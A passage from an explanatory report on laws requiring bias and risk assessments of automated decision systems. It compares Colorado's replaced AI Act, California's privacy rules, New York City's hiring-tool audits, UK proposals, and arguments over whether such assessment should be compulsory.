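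Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* describes how the state replaced its law before anyone had to complete an assessment under it. Companies called the requirements unworkable and especially burdensome for small firms. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

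The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Deployers will have to tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Developers must still tell deployers about known risks and limitations, and the kinds of personal data used for training.

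The replacement helps individuals challenge errors in their own cases, but it won't reliably reveal patterns. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy women and 5% of creditworthy men. Each person refused will get a letter explaining the decision, but none of the letters will show the difference between women and men. An assessment before release could have found it.

EPIC, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many industries likely to use such technology are exempt from Colorado's law and that individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

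### California and New York City

California's privacy law still requires assessments. Under regulations in force since 1 January 2026, companies covered by the law must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits before they use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026, and the first reports are due to the state's privacy agency by April 2028. The number of companies that comply is not yet known.

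The California rules on automated decisions apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters actually review every application could therefore use a scoring tool without being subject to them, although other uses of sensitive data can require an assessment. The rules also don't cover government bodies such as the benefit agency.

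New York City has the longest-running compulsory bias audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies, though it may be violating discrimination law.

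Few employers appear to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools don't influence decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, which is a serious flaw in a law that relies on publication.

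The city's own checks were little better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city had found one. These breaches are only possible ones, and 32 companies are too few to give a precise citywide rate, but the difference suggests that the city was missing most of what a careful review would find. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

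Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Even without a separate duty to test their systems, employers there have a reason to do so, because a discriminatory result is unlawful.

### The United Kingdom

UK law can already require a check before release. Public bodies must consider the effect of their policies on equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. But the duty doesn't specify which tests to run, and it took a lawsuit to establish the breach.

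The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that developers are too free to pass liability to deployers, who may be less able to spot the risks.

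The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The law would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk, and place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The government had two months to reply, until mid-November, but appears not to have published a response by early December.

Some witnesses had asked for more specific duties. *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026) calls for compulsory bias assessments of high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof when victims seek redress. An organisation that had to prove its system had not discriminated would have a strong reason to test the system before release and keep the results.

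### Whether assessment should be compulsory

The best argument for a legal duty is that organisations often don't look for harms they could find. Before selling the health-cost tool, its maker could have checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, but it did so only after outside researchers got in touch. Agencies withdrew systems when the federal deadline arrived, which is some evidence that a duty changes behaviour.

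A duty to assess risks before release can also make an organisation ask whether it needs a system at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and move straight to deciding how to use it. Rights of appeal apply only once a system is in use, which is too late to decide whether it is needed, and people can't use them if they don't know that a system was involved.

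Opponents object first to the burden of compliance. The EU's legislators found it "heavier than expected", in a passage that cites consultations but gives no amount. Almost anyone can spend ten hours on hazard analysis, but measuring small differences in error rates may take thousands of test cases that a small company doesn't have. This is a good argument for simplifying the requirements for small companies, but a weaker one for exempting a large lender. The AI Act already let small companies file simplified documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

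The objection about vagueness has better evidence. Under the original timetable, providers would have had to comply with the AI Act's requirements on 2 August 2026, more than two months before the EU recognised the first standard explaining how to meet any of them. New York's experience also shows the risk of letting employers decide for themselves whether a law covers them. But unclear requirements can be clarified, so vagueness is a much better reason for the EU's delay than for Colorado's repeal.

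The objection about innovation is harder to assess because these laws have hardly been tried. President Trump argues that state duties on algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and push developers into decisions based on race and sex. The civil society group ECNL told the UK committee that rights assessments would build public trust without hindering innovation, according to CADE's *ECNL urges UK to close regulatory gaps on AI*. Neither side has much data. However, the Trump administration kept many of its predecessor's requirements for federal agencies, including testing and impact assessment, so it evidently doesn't think that assessment makes AI unusable, although a government may reasonably demand more of itself than of private companies.

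The claim about race and sex is partly legal. xAI argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The repeal removed many of the disputed provisions, so the courts may never decide whether a state can require a company to look for discrimination in its own model.

Somebody has to check that organisations carry out their legal duties. The UK has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and in February 2026 they told the committee that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A regulator with a small budget could start by choosing a few assessments at random each year and asking for the test data behind them, which would give other organisations a reason to collect test data too.
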